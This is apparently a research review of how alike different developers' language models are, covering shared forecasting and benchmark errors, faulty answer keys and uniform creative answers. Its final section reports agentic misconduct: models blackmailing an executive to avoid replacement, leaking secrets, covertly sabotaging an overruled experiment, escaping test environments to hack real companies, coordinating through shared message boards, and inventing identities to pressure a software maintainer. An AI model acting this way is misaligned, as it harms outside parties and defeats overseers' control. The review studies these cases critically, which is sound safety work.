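*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured shared errors in forecasting rather than on multiple-choice tests. Spiro asked GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of each event in 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Because earlier research on human crowds found correlations of about 0.1 to 0.3, Spiro concluded that the three models behave almost like a single forecaster.

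The models may have seen some outcomes in training, because they made their forecasts in 2025 about events from as early as 2019. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models were correct and more than 95% confident. Removing them raised the average correlation only from 0.77 to 0.78. The filter misses questions whose outcome only one model had seen, but that kind of leakage would make the models' errors less alike.

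A larger problem is the baseline. Both errors subtract the same outcome, and this alone creates a strong correlation. Suppose two random number generators each produce a forecast between 0 and 1 without looking at the question, and half of the events happen. Their forecasts have a variance of 1/12, or 0.083, and the outcomes have a variance of 0.25. The correlation of their errors is then

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.083) = 0.75

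This is close to what Spiro measured, even though the two generators have nothing in common. Forecasters with some skill also have a high expected error correlation. If two forecasters are well calibrated, equally accurate and linked only through the outcome, the correlation of their errors equals their Brier score (the average squared error) divided by the variance of the outcomes. The three models had Brier scores between 0.16 and 0.18, and the variance cannot exceed 0.25, so the expected correlation is at least 0.64 to 0.73. This is only approximate because the models were overconfident, but it leaves little additional correlation to explain. The lower human figures come from other studies, not from people's errors on these questions, so they can't settle whether the models' errors are more correlated than people's.

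The same objection applies less strongly to Kim and colleagues' hiring test, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The errors of a typical pair of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. But the researchers calculated both models' errors by subtracting the same human rating, so any mistake or peculiarity in that rating counts as an error that both models share. The multiple-choice results don't have this weakness, because two models that miss a question can still choose different wrong answers.

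### Wrong answer keys

Several groups have checked how often a shared error comes from a mistake in the answer key, usually by looking for questions where many models agree on an answer that differs from the key.

Bradley found seven MMLU-Pro questions on which at least 36 of the 37 models gave the same wrong answer. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports a similar pattern on medical questions with twelve newer models. On 94 of the questions that all twelve missed, at least eight gave the same answer. An auditing model, Claude Opus 5.5, flagged the key on many of these, and a second reviewer instructed to defend the key still rejected it on 59, or 63%. On 45 of the 94, the reviewer's own answer matched the models' shared answer.

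Agreement among fewer models is much weaker evidence of a faulty answer key. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models chose the same option that the key marked wrong, then used GPT-5.4 to check the keys against authoritative sources. GPT-5.4 judged the key to be right on 653 questions (65%), meaning the models had made a real error together, and wrong on 238 (24%). *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) checked three GPQA questions by hand and found good evidence of a wrong key for only one, on which all seven model runs had agreed.

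Most of these audits rely on language models, which may share the errors they are supposed to detect. An auditor that makes the same error as the tested models would mark a correct answer key as wrong and the models' answers as right. The cybersecurity audit is less prone to this problem because its auditor had to search for sources, and the medical researchers released their flagged questions for doctors to review.

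Faulty answer keys could explain some of the similarity. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) provides the best estimate of how many MMLU questions are faulty. It checked a sample by hand and estimated that 6.49% of the whole test contains errors. In virology, the worst subject, 57% of the sampled questions had some fault, and the key was wrong in 33%. At the overall rate of 6.49%, about 910 of the MMLU questions in Helm would contain errors.

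Wrong answer keys probably explain only part of the excess agreement. For an average Helm pair, raising agreement from 33% to 60% through wrong keys alone would take about 920 questions on which the key is wrong and both models know the right answer. Nearly every faulty question would have to be of this kind. But many have unclear wording or several correct answers instead of a wrong key, and two average models both answer only about 59% of the test correctly. If half of the faulty questions have a wrong key and both models know the answer to 59% of those, wrong keys explain a little under a third of the excess.

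Wrong answer keys probably explain much less of the shared mistakes on the Hugging Face leaderboard. To account for these mistakes, about 1,500 questions, or one in eight, would need to have a wrong key and be answered correctly by both models. Yet two average models are both right on only about a third of the questions.

Wrong answer keys may matter more for the finding that accurate models share more errors. Suppose 3% of the keys on a four-option test are wrong, and models always know the right answer to those questions but choose randomly among the wrong options when they err elsewhere. Two weak models that are both marked wrong on 30% of the test will give the same answer on 40% of those questions. Two strong models that are both marked wrong on only 6% will agree on 67%, because half of those questions have wrong keys. Agreement rises steeply with accuracy even though the models share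 no mistaken beliefs. The effect would be strongest for the newest models, which make few real errors. In the medical audit, removing the 125 questions with rejected keys raised every model's accuracy by two to three points.

### Tempting wrong options

Even when the answer key is correct, a tempting wrong option can lead unrelated models to make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues note that more accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are closer to the correct one, which could also produce the trend they found. Suppose a question has ten options. If weak models that miss it choose at random among the nine wrong ones, two of them will agree 11% of the time. If stronger models can rule out seven of the nine, two that miss the question and guess between the remaining options will agree half the time.

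*Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that wrong options do attract models in this way. The paper fits a statistical model to the answers of 189 language models on 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks. It estimates how attractive each option is to models of different ability, separately from any preference for an answer's position. It predicted held-out answers better than methods that use only whether each answer was right.

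The text of an answer can be enough to make a model favor it. Bradley gave GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension questions without their passages and asked each one 1,200 times, with the options in random order. On three of them, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. When he removed the questions too and showed only the options, the model still strongly favored some of them, though not always the same ones.

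A fairer baseline would allow for these differences between options. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimates how often other models' wrong answers match on each GPQA question, then uses that rate to predict agreement for the pair under study. But if the other models share the pair's biases, the baseline will hide the similarity it is meant to reveal, as happened with Jo and colleagues' estimates of difficulty.

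Comparing models' answers with people's answers to the same questions would avoid this circularity. If people with similar scores chose the same wrong options as often as models do, the questions would be the main cause. Such comparisons are rare, and none of the large leaderboard studies includes one, but Spiro's forecasting data allow a small one. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters on Metaculus overestimated the likelihood of events in much the same subject areas as the three models did. Both overestimated the likelihood of technology events by an average of 25 percentage points. This suggests that the models learned their optimism from people, but the data cover only 199 questions in five subject areas, and the correlation of 0.87 between the two patterns is not quite statistically significant.

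### Letter habits, shared prompts and leaked questions

The other possible artefacts seem to matter less. The leaderboard records hold one answer per question, with the options in a single order, so a shared preference for certain letters could have raised Kim and colleagues' agreement figures. But the shuffled baselines in the table preserve each model's letter preferences, and they stay near one third, much lower than the observed agreement.

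Ali found that letter habits can also distort patterns of shared errors. Among 24 models, the strongest shared pattern of right and wrong answers, apart from overall skill, followed the position of the correct answer and not the content of the question. This pattern depended heavily on one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, which answered A in 81% of its replies. When Ali counted a question as correct only if a model was right in all four rotations of the answer options, little shared pattern remained beyond overall skill, and most of that seemed to come from two pairs of closely related models. This does not contradict the finding that models choose the same wrong option, because Ali recorded only whether each answer was right. It suggests that unrelated models share fewer specific gaps in knowledge than raw error patterns imply, although 500 questions may be too few to reveal small shared gaps.

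Models can also make the same mistake because they interpret an instruction in the same way. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to estimate how strongly different features affect an outcome, such as the price of a house. The correct answer was each feature's effect with the others held constant, but both models tended to give the effect of each feature considered alone. Their errors had correlations of 0.93 to 0.99, as high between the two models as between repeated answers from one model. Measuring both against the same true values raises these correlations, as it does in forecasting, but Zou and Liu identified a specific mistake behind much of the error, and rewording the prompt did not remove it. A customer who consulted both models would tend to get the same wrong answer, even if the models shared no false belief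 about houses.

Leaked test questions are a poor explanation for shared errors. A model that has memorized a question and its answer key will be marked correct even if the key is wrong, so leakage raises agreement on answers marked correct and hides some faulty keys. It could create shared errors only if models had learned the question with a different answer, for instance from a web page with a common mistake. Benchmark records alone are not enough to distinguish that effect of shared training data from the effect of a tempting wrong option.

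## Open-ended questions: how alike the answers are

Models can appear to share errors on a benchmark because the answer key is wrong or because one wrong option misleads them all. Neither explanation applies to open-ended questions, such as a request for a metaphor or a slogan. If models from different providers still give the same answer, the reason must lie in the models or in the request itself. Researchers can check the request by giving it to people and seeing whether their answers are also alike.

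### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,070 open-ended requests from the ChatGPT conversations in WildChat and selected 100 for detailed comparison. They put these to more than 70 models and focused on 25, the strongest or largest from the major families. Each model answered every request 50 times, with settings that let its answers vary. The researchers compared the answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

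Individual models repeated themselves. In 79% of model-request pairs, the 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. It was 0.82 between DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max, and 0.81 between DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o. In descriptions of an iPhone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models wrote the same motto for a social media page, but both were Qwen models and may have a common origin.

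The researchers also pooled all 1,250 answers to each request, picked the 50 most similar, and counted how many models had written them. If each model's answers were distinct from the other models' answers, all 50 would have come from one model, but on average they came from about eight.

Their main example is a request for a metaphor about time. A two-dimensional chart of the 1,250 answers shows a large group in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver.

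### A second look at the evidence

Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the time experiment with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They had a language model, Claude Fable 5, identify the metaphors for time in each of the 750 answers. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Another 33 metaphors were rarer. The shares add up to more than 100% because 132 answers offered several metaphors. Of the 617 answers with only one, 85.1% used a river.

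They found the same pattern in 2,150 of the original answers, from 43 open models. The river appeared in 90.2% of these, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. The original chart was misleading because flattening embeddings into two dimensions discards most of the differences between them. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own data, such a chart kept only 25% to 41% of the variation. In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe two visible regions on the chart instead of two clusters of answers.

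This correction does not make the models look more varied, because one dominant answer and many rare ones are more uniform than two clusters of similar size. But the answers about time were unusually uniform. Across twelve topics, including love, food and the internet, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that Claude Fable 5 could classify. If two models each followed these overall shares, both would choose the river about 72% of the time, but both would choose the leading idea on a typical topic only about 23% of the time.

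The fairer baseline described earlier also reduces the excess of similarity scores above 0.8. The remaining excess comes from comparing answers by the same model, so it mainly shows that models repeat themselves. The evidence that models from different providers give similar answers is weaker. The least similar pairs of models averaged 0.71, about the same as answers that express different ideas.

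The count of eight models is also hard to interpret. If it made no difference which model wrote an answer, the 50 most similar answers would come from about 22 of the 25 models. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody knows how many of 25 human writers would contribute to a similar set of 50. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human writers might also favor that metaphor. Without human answers to compare, we cannot tell whether the models are unusually alike or have learned a common human habit.

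### One-word answers from 105 models

One-word questions make that comparison easier, because researchers can count identical answers without embeddings. Parikh collected 78,348 usable answers to 96 prompts. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. Sahara was 99% of the answers for deserts, hammer was 95% for tools and rose was 92% for flowers. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58%. One prompt asked for any word, and models chose "serendipity" in 372 of 816 answers (46%). The next most common word, "apple", appeared 44 times.

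This pattern is stronger among the 87 models from major American, Chinese and enterprise developers than among the other 18, so small or obscure models do not cause it. The leading answer's average share was 64% in the first group and 56% in the second. The major developers' models also chose "serendipity" in 49% of their answers, compared with 28% for the others.

How often words appear in training text appears to explain little of this agreement. Parikh compared the models' answers with a list of word frequencies drawn from several large collections of text, and the leading answer was the most frequent word in only 14 of the 96 categories. For example, "potato" is a more common word than "carrot" but made up only 4 of the 828 vegetable answers. When models could choose any word, they gave 122 different words, among which "serendipity" ranked 113th by frequency. If models had picked among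 the same answers in proportion to word frequency, the leading answer would have averaged 12% of responses instead of 63%.

Word frequency still has some effect, because within a category, more common words tended to be given as answers more often. The test also doesn't rule out shared training text as a cause, because Parikh measured only how often a word appears overall, not how often it appears as an example of a vegetable. Open models moved furthest toward the common answers during supervised fine-tuning, though their base models already favored many of those answers.

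For 20 categories, Parikh could compare the models with the American students in the older survey. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of them. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers. Two students would both name oak about 10% of the time, compared with about 90% for two models. Models also rarely gave the students' second choices. For example, 14% of students named orange as their first fruit, but only 3 of the 828 model answers were orange.

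One exception was occupations, where the most common answer, doctor, made up almost the same share of answers in both groups. The other was countries, because 66% of the students named the United States, their own country, while the models named it twice in 820 answers and spread their choices across Japan, France, Canada and others.

The comparison is imperfect because the students listed as many examples as they could, while each model gave one answer. The 20 categories also lean toward those with an obvious example. But the difference is probably too large for these problems to explain, and it remains when each model gets only one vote. On the 14 categories with complete survey data, the leading answer got 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the students'. About 92% of the models' votes went to an answer that at least one student had given, so models mostly choose ordinary human answers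 but use far fewer of them.

### Other comparisons with people

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models. The tasks were to list unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a fork (the Alternate Uses Task), to produce a chain of associated words, and to name ten unrelated nouns. For the main comparison, they kept one model from each of seven developers so that related models wouldn't inflate the similarity. Individually, the models scored as well as people or better, but their answers were much more alike than people's. The peer-reviewed version, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026), reached the same conclusion.

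Participants in online studies may use chatbots, which would make human answers look more like the models'. Wenger and Kenett removed 12 of their original 114 participants as suspected bots and also used answers that other researchers had collected in person before chatbots were common. Their seven models all date from 2024, but the other comparisons include much newer ones.

*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the sentences that models and people picked out in 120 web documents. The people had highlighted passages for their own purposes, without knowing they were part of a study, on a site that does not normally show readers each other's highlights. The researchers asked 18 models from 11 developers to rank the sentences in each document by importance and kept the top fifth of each ranking. In a typical document of 70 sentences,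 two readers shared about 4.1 of 14 chosen sentences, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared 8.7.

Some of this overlap comes from a preference for sentences of a certain length or near the start of a document. Nakayashiki and Watanabe estimated this part by repeatedly replacing each chosen sentence with another of similar position and length. They subtracted the resulting overlap from the actual one:

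excess agreement = actual overlap − overlap expected from position and length

Both overlaps are percentages of the sentences chosen. The difference between them is 62.3 − 42.0 = 20.3 points for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, and 29.2 − 25.2 = 4.0 points for two readers.

| Pair | Excess agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and a second answer from GPT-5.4 | 27.2 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 20.3 |
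| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, with sentences selected as for the readers | 12.2 |
| GPT-4o and a second answer from GPT-4o | 10.1 |
| Median of all 153 pairs of models | 9.3 |
| Median pair of small models | 4.1 |
| Two readers | 4.0 |
| Median pair of older sentence-selection programs | −0.2 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 agreed with each other about twice as much as GPT-4o agreed with itself. The older programs, which pick sentences by simple statistical rules, showed no excess agreement, so an automatic procedure alone is not enough to create it. Small models agreed about as much as two readers did, and 28 of the 153 pairs agreed less than that. Most of the excess agreement came from large, recent models.

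The comparison favored the models because the researchers kept each model's highest-ranked sentences but, since readers don't rank their highlights, took a random selection of each reader's. When they selected randomly from the models' choices too, the gap between how much GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 agreed and how much two readers agreed fell from 16.3 to 8.2 points. The gap disappeared among readers who had highlighted far more than the required number of sentences, but with so much random selection the test could no longer detect any agreement.

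The models were also told to rank sentences by importance, while the readers had no instructions. People who all try to find the important sentences might agree more than people who highlight whatever interests them. When the researchers instead asked a model to predict what readers would highlight, its agreement with itself fell to 39% of the usual level. Some of the similarity between models may therefore come from giving them all the same goal.

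Estimates of reasonable amounts show a less consistent pattern. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models from six developers and 500 people about 25 legal situations, such as how long the police should hold a driver at a traffic stop. The models' answers usually varied less than people's. On the share of profits a car manufacturer should spend on extra safety, the models' answers were typically within 2 percentage points of their median, while people's were within 5 points of theirs. Most models answered that exactly 24 hours was the right notice for a landlord to give before entering a home. But the models' answers varied more than people's on a few questions, including how long the government may detain an immigrant before deportation. Although the models disagreed about the number of days, they mostly gave longer periods than people did.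 Their median was 90 days against 10 for people, and a model's answer was longer than a person's in about 94% of comparisons.

### Whether models are becoming more alike

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They gave each model ten Alternate Uses prompts and the 100 requests from the Hivemind study, then sorted the models into nine periods by release date. Within each period, they measured the distance between answers from different providers' models. The distance is one minus the cosine similarity, so a smaller value means more similar answers.

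On the Alternate Uses Task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest. On the real user requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time drawing one model at random from each provider in each period, and the distance fell for both sets of prompts every time.

The repeated draws show that the decline does not depend on which model represents a provider. They don't show whether it would hold for other prompts, and the Alternate Uses result is based on only ten objects. Each model also answered each prompt only once, so the study can't distinguish models becoming more alike from each model's own answers becoming less varied. Suppose two models choose evenly from the same ten ideas. Their answers match 10% of the time. If both later choose evenly from the same two ideas, their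 answers match 50% of the time. Their preferences were already identical, so the increase comes from less variety within each model. Someone who asks each provider once would see more repetition from either change.

Answer length could also have contributed to the decline. Patel and colleagues turned each full list of uses into one embedding, and longer lists may look more alike because they cover more of the obvious uses. They leave checks on answer length to future work.

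Parikh's census also covers several years of releases, and the trends differ by provider. The table gives the average surprisal of selected models in bits. A lower score means that other models give the same answers more often.

| Provider's models | Earlier release | Later releases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | 2.06 (GPT-3.5) | 1.24 (GPT-6.1 Sol) |
| Google's Gemini | 2.11 (2.5 Pro) | 1.13 (3.6 Flash) |
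| xAI's Grok | 1.82 (4.20) | 1.17 (4.5), then little change |
| Alibaba's Qwen | 1.98 (2.5 72B) | 1.20 to 1.57 (Qwen 3 models) |
| DeepSeek | 1.61 (V3, March 2025 version) | 3.23 (V3.2), then 1.81 (V4 Pro) |
| Anthropic's Claude | 2.29 (Claude 3 Haiku) | 1.00 (Opus 4.5), then 1.12 to 1.98 (newer models) |

Four providers' models became more conventional. Claude models did too at first, and Opus 4.5 is the most conventional of all 105 models. Some later Claude releases moved away from the common answers (Opus 5 at 1.67, Fable 5 at 1.76 and Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98), while others stayed close to them (Sonnet 5 at 1.19 and Opus 5.5 at 1.35). Some of the apparent trend comes from comparing models of different sizes. When Parikh compared large models only with large ones and small models with small ones, the overall decline across the six providers was weak enough to be chance.

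Nakayashiki and Watanabe found excess agreement of 5.6 points between models from 2024 and 17.8 points between models from 2026. But most of their 2024 models were open and none was a leading model, while most of their 2026 models were closed and half were leading models. When they later added four newer OpenAI models, agreement with an earlier leading model showed no upward trend. Those models span only a few months, so a slower change is still possible. For now, the evidence that leading models are alike is much stronger than the evidence that they are becoming more alike.

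### Asking for something unusual

Schaeffer and colleagues tried to get more varied answers by rewording their request for a metaphor in five ways, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The strongest rewordings reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas rose only slightly, from the equivalent of 3.3 equally common ones to 4.0, which could be chance. The rewordings also doubled the share of answers that Claude Fable 5 could not classify, so even the drop in the most common idea's share is uncertain.

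When models avoid the most common answer, they often choose the same alternative. Among answers to Parikh's condiment question that weren't ketchup, 91% were mustard, and among inventors other than Edison, 95% were Tesla. In an earlier version of the census with 44 models, the models named 12 different fruits when asked for an unusual one, compared with 4 when asked for any fruit. But durian made up 44% of the unusual-fruit answers, and the three most common made up 84%. Claude Fable 5 answers mango every time it names a fruit, which is less unusual than it looks, because mango is the models' most common answer other than apple.

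Other researchers found similar results on creative tasks. When Wenger and Kenett's instructions encouraged creativity, the models' answers became slightly more varied, but still less so than people's. In *IDEAFix* (2026), particular design briefs and prompting strategies made individual ideas more novel, but different models' ideas still had much in common and leaned heavily toward digital technology. Rewording a request may therefore do more to change which answer models share than to make their answers differ.

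### How much depends on the question and the measure

Similarity varies widely between questions. In Parikh's census, the most common answer made up 99% of responses for deserts but only 31% for countries and 23% for virtues. Small changes in wording can matter as much. Diamond made up 30% of answers when Parikh asked for a gemstone, but 88% when the question asked for "a precious stone", the wording of the student survey. The answer format matters too. Picasso was the most common painter when models had to answer in one word, but Vincent van Gogh was the most common when they could write more.

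The size of the result also depends on the measure. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 choose about twice as many sentences in common as two readers do. Their agreement is five times as high as the readers' after the correction for position and length, and three times as high after the models' choices go through the same random selection.

However, leading models from different providers also agree more than people do when agreement is measured by exact word matches or by which sentences they highlight, so the finding does not depend on embeddings or on any one baseline. It is well established for short answers and for choosing important sentences, and likely holds for creative tests. It is less certain for long, realistic requests, because the Hivemind study has no human answers to compare with.

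Someone who wants new ideas will therefore often gain less from a second provider's model than from a second person. None of these comparisons identifies the cause, and models that give the same metaphor may still make different mistakes in other work.

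## Case reports: the same misconduct in agents from several developers

Companies increasingly let AI agents send emails, edit files and run software with little supervision. A customer with agents from two providers needs to know whether both would break the same rules in the same situation. Evidence on this question comes from staged experiments and incidents that developers disclosed in 2026.

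### A staged test of 16 models

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from seven developers in fictional companies. Each model managed a company's email and could send messages without approval. In the main scenario, the researchers instructed the model to promote American interests. It then read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace it with a model that had different goals. The researchers counted how often the model used the affair to blackmail him. In another scenario, the model could leak secret designs to a supposed rival company that shared its goal.

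The researchers deliberately closed off the harmless alternatives. For example, the emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that nobody could overrule him in time. The researchers ran each model 100 times on each version. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among each developer's models.

| Developer (number of models) | Blackmail, with a goal conflict and a threat of replacement | Blackmail, with the threat only | Leak, with the goal conflict only |
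|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (7) | 10–96% | 1–86% | 4–100% |
| OpenAI (3) | 15–80% | 0–6% | 6–99% |
| Google (2) | 95–96% | 73–78% | 100% |
| xAI (1) | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek (1) | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Alibaba (1) | 9% | 0% | 76% |
| Meta (1) | 0% | 0% | 44% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak came from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, in one of 100 runs. The pressures in the scenario therefore caused the misconduct.

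Anthropic's researchers took the consistency across providers as a sign of a fundamental risk rather than a quirk of one company's approach (Fortune, 2025). The results only partly support this. Every model misbehaved in at least one version, but the rates varied widely. Anthropic's own models covered almost the whole range, so knowing who built a model doesn't help much in predicting how often it will misbehave.

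A model's misconduct rate in one scenario, even when measured precisely over a hundred runs, is also a poor guide to its rate in another. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 80% of runs when it faced both pressures and never when it faced only replacement, yet it leaked designs in 99% of leak-scenario runs. Across the 16 models, the correlation between the blackmail rate under both pressures and the leak rate was only about 0.46.

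The comparison also depends on the scenarios, which the researchers had reworded repeatedly to make two Claude models, Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4, misbehave more often. Other developers' models might look worse in scenarios tuned to them. Changing details of the prompt also affected a single model's results as much as switching providers did. Claude Opus 4 leaked designs in 84% of runs when its assigned goal was individual autonomy, and in 2% when the goal was to put ethical principles first.

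The setting was artificial, and some models may have detected that. When the researchers asked Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test. Its stated conclusions may not reflect what drove its behavior, so these rates do not show how often it would blackmail a real person. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use when it published the results.

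### Covert sabotage in one model

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, found a behavior that was almost unique to one model. They simulated an AI laboratory in which a manager had overruled the agent's objection to an experiment on another model, and ran the scenario 20 times with each of twelve models from six developers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 did so once, and the other ten models never did.

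Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was among those ten, so even here the difference was between models, not providers. Twenty runs are too few to rule out rare sabotage, since a model that sabotages up to about 16% of runs could plausibly show none.

Open interference was much more common. All twelve models stopped or changed the experiment without permission in some runs and told the team. Among Anthropic's five models, the number of such runs ranged from 2 to 13 out of 20, a wider spread than among the other developers' models. Agents from all six developers therefore sometimes overrode their instructions, but only one regularly hid it.

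These results have the same limitation as the 2025 test. The researchers had refined the scenario mainly with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and a different version might have led another model to commit covert sabotage. Gemini 3.1 Pro also mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, more often than any other model.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI said the models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test (Michigan Public, *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*, 2026). It later found that the models had also used an internal message board to help each other (Fortune, 2026).

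The disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, a later search of about 481 million transcripts found a fourth incident, from January.

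In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems. Mann identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May (The Business Times, *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*).

Four leading developers had reported similar misconduct within two months. Most of the cases, however, came from tests run by Irregular, a company that tests models for developers. Its tests produced Anthropic's first three incidents and all of Meta's and Google's. OpenAI also reported a break-in during an Irregular test, separate from the one at Hugging Face.

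Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces most of the incidents to a single scenario in which models were asked to obtain data from a fictional company. The company's name matched a real web domain, and the test environment was connected to the internet. In a small fraction of runs, models from several developers attacked the real domain. In Anthropic's prompt, Claude had also been told that it was in a simulation without internet access.

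The incident resembles a benchmark question with a faulty answer key, in that every model received the same misleading situation and some responded in the same way. Irregular points out that the real site lacked common protections, so most leading models could break into it easily, and concludes that the incident reveals little about any particular model. Irregular has an interest in blaming the set-up, but the details support its conclusion.

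The table separates the cases in Irregular's tests from the others, several of which come from a list of such incidents kept by Willison (2026), a software developer.

| Developer | In Irregular's tests | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model broke into a real website that shared the fictional target's name. | Models broke into Hugging Face. Agents exchanged messages on public wikis. An agent overstepped in a UK government test. |
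| Anthropic | Three models broke into the systems of three organizations. | Agents overstepped in the same UK test. Agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a US State Department website. |
| Google | Gemini broke into the systems of three companies. | No case in these accounts |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 broke into one company's systems. | No case in these accounts |

Without Irregular's tests, the evidence covers two developers instead of four, and the remaining cases from those two arose under varied conditions. The main contrast, drawn in Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), is that the Meta and Anthropic incidents began with configuration errors, while OpenAI's agent found its own way onto the internet.

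### One test, seven models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, provides the closest comparison between developers. In July 2026, it ran two simulated cybersecurity challenges 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions outside the permitted scope. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add harmful code to a public software project and invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

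Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. That count exaggerates the difference, because most of Mythos 5's actions came from one agent's sustained effort. Counting runs is fairer. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). If the runs were independent and the two models had the same underlying rate, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

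However, the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so one overstepping run could have led to more. The difference between the two models is probably real, but 21% and 3% are unreliable estimates of how often each would overstep elsewhere.

The other five models took no such actions in their 44 runs. AISI does not explain why in its public account. The models may have been more careful, or less able to find a way around the obstacles. The difference matters to a customer because, if a model was only less capable, a more capable successor may overstep.

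Agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated with each other without being asked to. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages on the board inside its test environment and on public wikis, and Anthropic's did something similar in AISI's test. Common training could explain this similarity, but so could the situation, since many copies of one model were working on the same problem and could write to places that other copies could read.

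### What agents did once they had doubts

The Claude models in Irregular's tests responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognized that its targets were real in all four runs and continued anyway. Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. It published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. According to Google, Gemini also stopped in all three of its cases.

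Opus 4.7 and Gemini both attacked a real company that shared its name with a fictional target, which makes their responses easier to compare than most. But the comparison is between four Opus 4.7 runs and a single disclosed Gemini break-in, and the evidence for Gemini's restraint is Google's own description. The two models may also have received different instructions about internet access. Anthropic gives a similar warning about comparing its own three models, which worked on different scenarios. Every agent that stopped did so only after it had entered the system.

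### Training pressure or test conditions

Developers could produce the same misconduct by training models in similar ways. If reinforcement learning scores only whether an agent reached its goal, it strengthens whatever actions led to it, including ones the developers would have forbidden. This can happen even if two companies share no data, as long as both reward results without checking how the agent achieved them.

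AISI's findings fit this explanation. The agents overstepped to complete their task, and AISI thinks near-impossible tasks are more likely to push models towards such conduct. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the challenge had no permitted solution. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed.

OpenAI's case may offer more direct evidence. In its timeline of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI mentions a reward signal and a training run that began in May. Willison suspects the agents were still learning security tasks and had not yet received their later safety training, although he says he knows little about how this training works in practice. A lack of safety training cannot explain the incidents in Irregular's tests with Claude, because Anthropic reports that those models had already received it.

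The task alone may explain much of the conduct. Anthropic and AISI had both told agents to break into a target, and neither had set clear limits on where they could look. Any capable agent might use an open route to its goal under those conditions, whatever its training. AISI had not forbidden deceiving people, because it expected the models' safety training to prevent that.

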